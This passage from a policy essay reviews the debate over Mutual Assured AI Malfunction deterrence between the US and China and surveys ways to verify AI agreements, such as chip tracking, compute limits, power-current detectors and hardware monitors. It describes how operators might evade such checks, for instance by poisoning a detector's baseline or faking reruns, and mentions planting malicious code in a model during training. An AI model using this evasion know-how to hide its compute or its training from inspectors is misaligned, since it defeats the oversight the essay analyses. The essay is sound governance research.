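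Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is a form of preemption, so it does not depend on retaliation or on identifying the saboteur. They add that even a state determined to race might choose less dangerous methods if its rivals tied their threats to an intelligence recursion.

This answers part of the objection, because a saboteur does not need the equivalent of a secure second strike. But critics also worry that the target will retaliate against the saboteur, and that worry remains even if MAIM does not depend on retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja use the American warning about cyberattacks to show that vague threats can work, but the same warning also gives China a reason not to sabotage American data centers.

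Secrecy would lower the risk of retaliation, but Hendrycks and Khoja also want to use early sabotage to warn the rival that it has crossed a line. If the rival does not know who damaged its project, or mistakes the damage for an ordinary fault, it will not know what to stop doing. The saboteur has to reveal enough for the rival to understand the warning, which also lets the rival know whom to retaliate against.

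However, critics may underestimate what sabotage could achieve. Delaney suggests that China could plant malicious code in an American model during training, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then not trust the model with military work. The difficulty of seeing inside an AI system would help the saboteur, because the owner could not easily prove that the model had not been tampered with. Delaney also considers nuclear explosions high above the United States, which could damage electronics over a wide area and set AI back by years. He thinks China would be far less likely to do this than to launch cyberattacks.

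So the most destructive options are the hardest to believe, and the others may only cause delay. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if developers made their projects very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and a mistake about what was happening in a data center would be far more dangerous.

### Whether states know that they are in such a regime

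A threat cannot deter a state that has not noticed it. Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments do not yet operate by MAIM's rules. They regard training an AI system as normal and firing missiles at a data center as outrageous, but MAIM would require them to see a large training run as close to an act of war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that MAIM can work only if the main actors already believe in it. A leader who does not expect sabotage has no reason to hold back, and may mistake the first attack for unprovoked aggression.

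Hendrycks and Khoja think governments will learn. They argue that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI, nor do military cyber units to prepare attacks on data centers, and that analysts in Washington and probably Beijing already understand the stakes. They add that norms can change, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

Agencies probably make such preparations, but secret plans do not deter anyone, because the rival's leaders have to expect the attack before they decide whether to race. MAD also became familiar after the world had seen what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Other countries learn much less from covert sabotage, particularly if the victim also keeps it secret.

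In early 2026, after Hendrycks and Khoja had replied, Mazarr found that neither government seemed to be thinking in MAIM's terms. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay ahead. Most reports suggested Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. Delaney adds that influential people in China seem more skeptical than influential Americans that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. If the Chinese skeptics are wrong, China might watch American laboratories closely and still fail to recognize the danger.

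A shock could quickly change these beliefs. It might give both governments the shared understanding that MAIM needs, or it might leave them frightened, with no agreed red lines and no practice in discussing them. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side searching the other's AI program for signs of danger. Hendrycks and Khoja's advice to start talking early is sound even if MAIM deters no one.

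### Simulations and forecasts

No state has openly tried MAIM, so the closest thing to a trial is a tabletop exercise. Abecassis reports on two, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players acting for the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed AI development on both sides. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped it altogether, though he calls this a limited sample.

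The games offer some support to each side of the debate. Sabotage was common and the situation stayed stable, which counts against the fear that any attack would lead to war. But the prospect of sabotage did not deter players from carrying on with their projects, and sabotage mostly just slowed them down. The games are limited evidence, because players risk nothing real and the results depend on the designers' assumptions about how sabotage works, which is one of the points in dispute.

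Delaney assigns a probability to each step of the argument, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If it does so, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. The chance that all three happen is therefore about 25 percent. These figures are personal judgments, and small changes to them matter. Lowering each by ten points gives 15 percent, and raising each by ten points gives 39 percent. Delaney thinks that even if a MAIM regime emerged, it would last only if states could verify that their rivals were complying, because otherwise each would be under pressure to break out first.

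## What could be verified, and which strategies need less verification

Most proposals for AI verification would check the inputs developers need, mainly chips, and what developers do with those chips, such as training a new model. They would not measure capability itself, which has no agreed unit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that each declared use of chips is what the state claims, and they must rule out undeclared uses, whether in known data centers or hidden ones. Even if inspectors could prove that a developer trained a model with less than a certain amount of compute, somebody would still have to show that models below that limit are safe.

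### Counting chips and finding data centers

A count of chips would start at the factories. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC makes almost all of the world's advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Under an agreement, inspectors at these companies could register each new AI chip and follow it to a monitored data center.

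Chips sold before the count began are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. But the data centers Epoch had identified held only 15 percent of the chips. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments could find more. Still, hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner.

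Satellites can reliably identify data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100 chips. A smaller one can look like an ordinary building. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that as dangerous AI comes to need fewer chips, searching for hidden data centers will stop working before tracking new chips does.

The owner of a registered chip could also prove roughly where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks on the location, users and uses of exported chips that the United States could introduce in about a year, and suggests that similar checks could help monitor an international agreement. Timing a chip's answers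 does not reveal what it is computing, and a thief who extracted its secret key could answer from somewhere else. The check would also not cover China's own chips unless China agreed to take part.

David Abecassis, who criticized MAIM's main red line in his analysis for MIRI, would draw red lines earlier, at chip fabrication and large data centers. These come closer to meeting his conditions for a good red line than an intelligence recursion does, because a rival needs the chips before it can start a recursion and large construction projects are hard to hide. But both countries already use such data centers for ordinary business, so a threat to attack one because of its size is harder to believe than a threat to stop a bid for superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that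 states limit training by treaty and track the chips. As Koopmanschap and Barten describe the plan, states would gather their AI chips in monitored facilities and switch off any whose use inspectors could not verify.

### Why a fixed compute limit stops working

Suppose that an agreement requires states to declare every training run of 10^27 operations or more. Assume that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 manages in practice, and that a run lasts 100 days. One chip then performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations during the run, so a run at the limit needs about 290,000 chips. Assume also that better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year. A developer could then reach the same capability with far fewer chips:

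| Years after the agreement | Operations needed | Chips needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 290,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 96,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 11,000 |

After one year, a developer could train the model the agreement was meant to cover and declare nothing. Shortly after the third year, the training run would fit in a data center small enough for satellites to miss. A developer willing to train for 200 days could use such a data center sooner, because the longer run needs only half as many chips.

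States could lower the limit every year, but they would have to agree on how fast algorithms were improving, and developers keep their best algorithms secret. A lower limit would also cover more companies and more harmless work. Some gains need no new training run, since reasoning models can do better by computing for longer before they answer. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) addresses the harder problem of checking limits on AI research itself, and acknowledges that studying this problem could also guide evaders.

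### Checking what the chips are doing

A developer that declares a training run could save copies of the model at intervals and publish a digital fingerprint of each copy. If it later altered a copy, the fingerprint would no longer match. Inspectors could then rerun a few randomly chosen stretches of the run on their own secure cluster and check whether they got the same results. This would confirm that the declared run took place, but it would not show that the developer did nothing else. So inspectors would also compare the declared work with what the data center could have done. If it could have performed 10^27 operations and the declared work accounts for only 7 × 10^26, the operator would have to explain the rest. Baker and colleagues list several unsolved problems with these checks, including how to detect code and data that a developer has designed to pass a partial rerun.

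Sensors outside the chips might catch hidden work as it happens. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of its current. He built a detector by fitting a statistical model to the electrical pattern of permitted work, which was either running a finished AI model or sitting idle. The detector flagged anything that looked different, so it needed no examples of cheating. Kimpson then hid training on the chip, for instance by alternating it with permitted work. On the test day, the detector caught all 188 hidden episodes that he scored, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

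An operator could defeat this detector by secretly training a model while inspectors recorded the permitted work. Kimpson simulated this by adding 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches that set the alarm threshold. The detector then missed one kind of hidden training completely and raised no extra alarms to show that anything was wrong. He used a small model and did not test an operator that adapted to the detector.

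At one false alarm every 8.8 hours per chip, a data center with the 290,000 chips in the compute example would produce about 33,000 false alarms an hour. That rate is uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run would disturb thousands of chips at once. But Kimpson's experiment used only one chip, so it cannot show how well that would work.

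*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a network tap that would capture all traffic between a data center and the outside world. Inspectors could later replay the inputs elsewhere and check whether the outputs match. The tap would not detect a secret transmitter inside the building, so inspectors would still need to monitor the site physically.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a separate processor beside the AI chip to monitor how it is used, with a sealed enclosure to protect both from tampering. The processor could certify that the chip had followed a rule without revealing the model or its data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers both building such monitors into new chips and adding them to existing ones.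 Some of the security features this requires are already common in AI chips, but the full system is still a proposal. It would not cover chips without a monitor, and each state would have to be sure that the other had not planted a flaw in the hardware.

People can detect things that devices miss. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs, staff interviews and ordinary spying the methods closest to ready, since they need little new technology. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. On-site inspectors can count machines and question engineers, but they may also learn secrets unrelated to the agreement. MAIM's proponents suggest that AI systems could inspect code and commands on site and report only whether the project complied. Everything else the AI had read could then be erased, which is impossible with a human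 inspector. But both states would have to trust the inspecting model, and the inspected state could write code to fool it.

Baker and colleagues conclude that it will probably remain possible to circumvent the devices until engineers make substantial progress. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is more hopeful. Its *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that states could verify compliance with rules on AI work in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort, which no government has yet done. The two assessments are compatible.

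### What an inspection gives away

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites, but every visit was also a chance to spy. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

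In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) uses this episode to explain a trade-off that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman identified. A state needs enough access to be sure that its rival is complying, but that access can also reveal weaknesses the state could exploit in a later war. If any inspection thorough enough to provide assurance would also reveal too much, the two sides cannot agree on one. Coe and Vaynman think this helps explain why arms control is so rare.

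Daley applies the idea to AI by imagining an agreement under which the United States and China must declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly run technical body would compare them with chip inventories and ask for access when it found discrepancies. Both sides could still build more powerful AI, but each would have some warning of what the other was doing. To check even this modest promise, the technical body might need to know how many chips a laboratory has, how it connects them and how heavily it uses them. A rival with that information could work out how fast the country could mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks were and which sites did military work.

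The trade-off is especially severe under MAIM, because a state that accepted inspections to avoid sabotage would be helping its rival choose targets. MAIM's proponents want projects to remain vulnerable to disruption anyway, but a state will accept that vulnerability more readily if it trusts its rival's assurance.

Better technology does not necessarily make verification easier. Daley points out that the AI tools that detect a hidden training run can also extract secrets from apparently harmless records, including records that a rival stored years earlier. The inspected state therefore releases less data, its rival becomes more suspicious and demands more, and each demand renews the fear of spying. Daley proposes monitoring that lets inspectors learn only whether the state is complying, and lets the state check what they took. He calls this filterability and concedes that nobody knows whether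 it would work against a hostile government. Detection must also be fast, because it is too late to prevent a forbidden run once the developer has trained and copied the model.

Daley assumes that neither side expects a small lead to bring lasting dominance. If the leader expected that, it would have no reason to warn its rival. MAIM is based on the fear that a small lead could become permanent, so states would find such an agreement hardest to reach in the situation MAIM was designed for.

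### The politics of verification

Arms control works best for weapons that outsiders can tell apart from civilian equipment. A missile silo has no civilian use, whereas a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are closely intertwined and often identical. Inspectors looking for military AI would have to search much of the economy.

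Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognizable. Members might require military AI to carry verifiable watermarks, run on distinct hardware or follow particular safety protocols. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, since governments might pay more for compliant systems and shut other suppliers out of valuable markets. The cartel could make later weapons agreements easier to verify. It would help much less with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), because a commercial laboratory could start an intelligence recursion with a model that had no military label.

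In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) warn AI researchers against confusing two kinds of nuclear verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries' civilian nuclear programs stay civilian. Arms control treaties let states check each other's promises about weapons, sometimes through intrusive inspections and sometimes entirely from a distance. An AI agreement might need both kinds, but inspecting civilian laboratories would not settle what Washington could demand to see of a Chinese military program. Panda and McKeon argue that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, both domestic and international, and they expect the same for AI. They still want technical work to start now, so that methods are ready if the politics change.

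NIPP (2026), a US defense think tank, has already published a case against an agreement, arguing that American courts would enforce a treaty at home while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that China did not comply. It adds that China is behind and would gain by slowing everyone else down. Verification is meant to address this worry about cheating, but Daley notes that opponents can treat any remaining doubt as proof that an agreement is unverifiable.

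Some on the Chinese side are interested in verification. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong favors tamper-evident records and cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about a model's inner workings. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which has Chinese and Western contributors, explores how the two countries could turn broad goals into claims that each could check. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that Beijing has no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced AI. It expects the process to take at least one to two years and lead to several overlapping arrangements instead of a single treaty.

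The US and China have taken some first steps. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two governments would hold talks on AI by November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), they also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. His account, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026), included no procedure for checking the promise.

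That promise would be very hard to check, since a military could remove the human from a decision by changing its software. The warning channel is more useful for the problems that MAIM raises. A government that saw suspicious activity in a rival's data center could ask about it before attacking, though it would still have to decide whether to believe the answer.

### Strategies that depend less on a rival's secrets

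If verification remains weak, a state can try to make its safety depend less on what its rival is hiding. RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026) considers riding out a rival's breakthrough instead of attacking to prevent it. A state following this approach would protect its nuclear forces, strengthen its cyber defenses and prepare to catch up quickly. It would not need to know exactly when a rival crossed some threshold, so a false alarm would be much less likely to start a war. Fearon's argument that nuclear forces would survive even superintelligence supports this approach. The approach's main weakness is that nobody can test the preparations against capabilities that do not exist yet. If a rival's lead grew as fast as MAIM's proponents fear, or if the rival lost control of its AI, a state that had waited might not get a second chance.

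Michael Mazarr favors mutual restraint and resilience. Each side would avoid the steps that most alarm the other and prepare its society and armed forces to withstand a surprise. Resilience makes restraint less risky, because a state that can absorb some cheating does not have to detect all of it. But restraint has to be mutual, and each government may suspect the other of racing in secret. Trump has also said he is reluctant to add new guardrails because he wants to preserve America's lead. Some forms of resilience could also alarm the other side, as Hendrycks and Khoja warn about heavily hardened AI projects.

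A state could also begin alone. Patell and Guest (2026) argue for demonstrated restraint, in which a state shows its rivals that it is holding back. By Fearon's reasoning about signals, rivals will believe this only if the state makes a real sacrifice, such as delaying a large training run or opening a data center to foreign inspectors. But a state can hold back at the sites it shows its rivals while racing at a hidden one, and the more they fear this, the less a visible sacrifice will reassure them.
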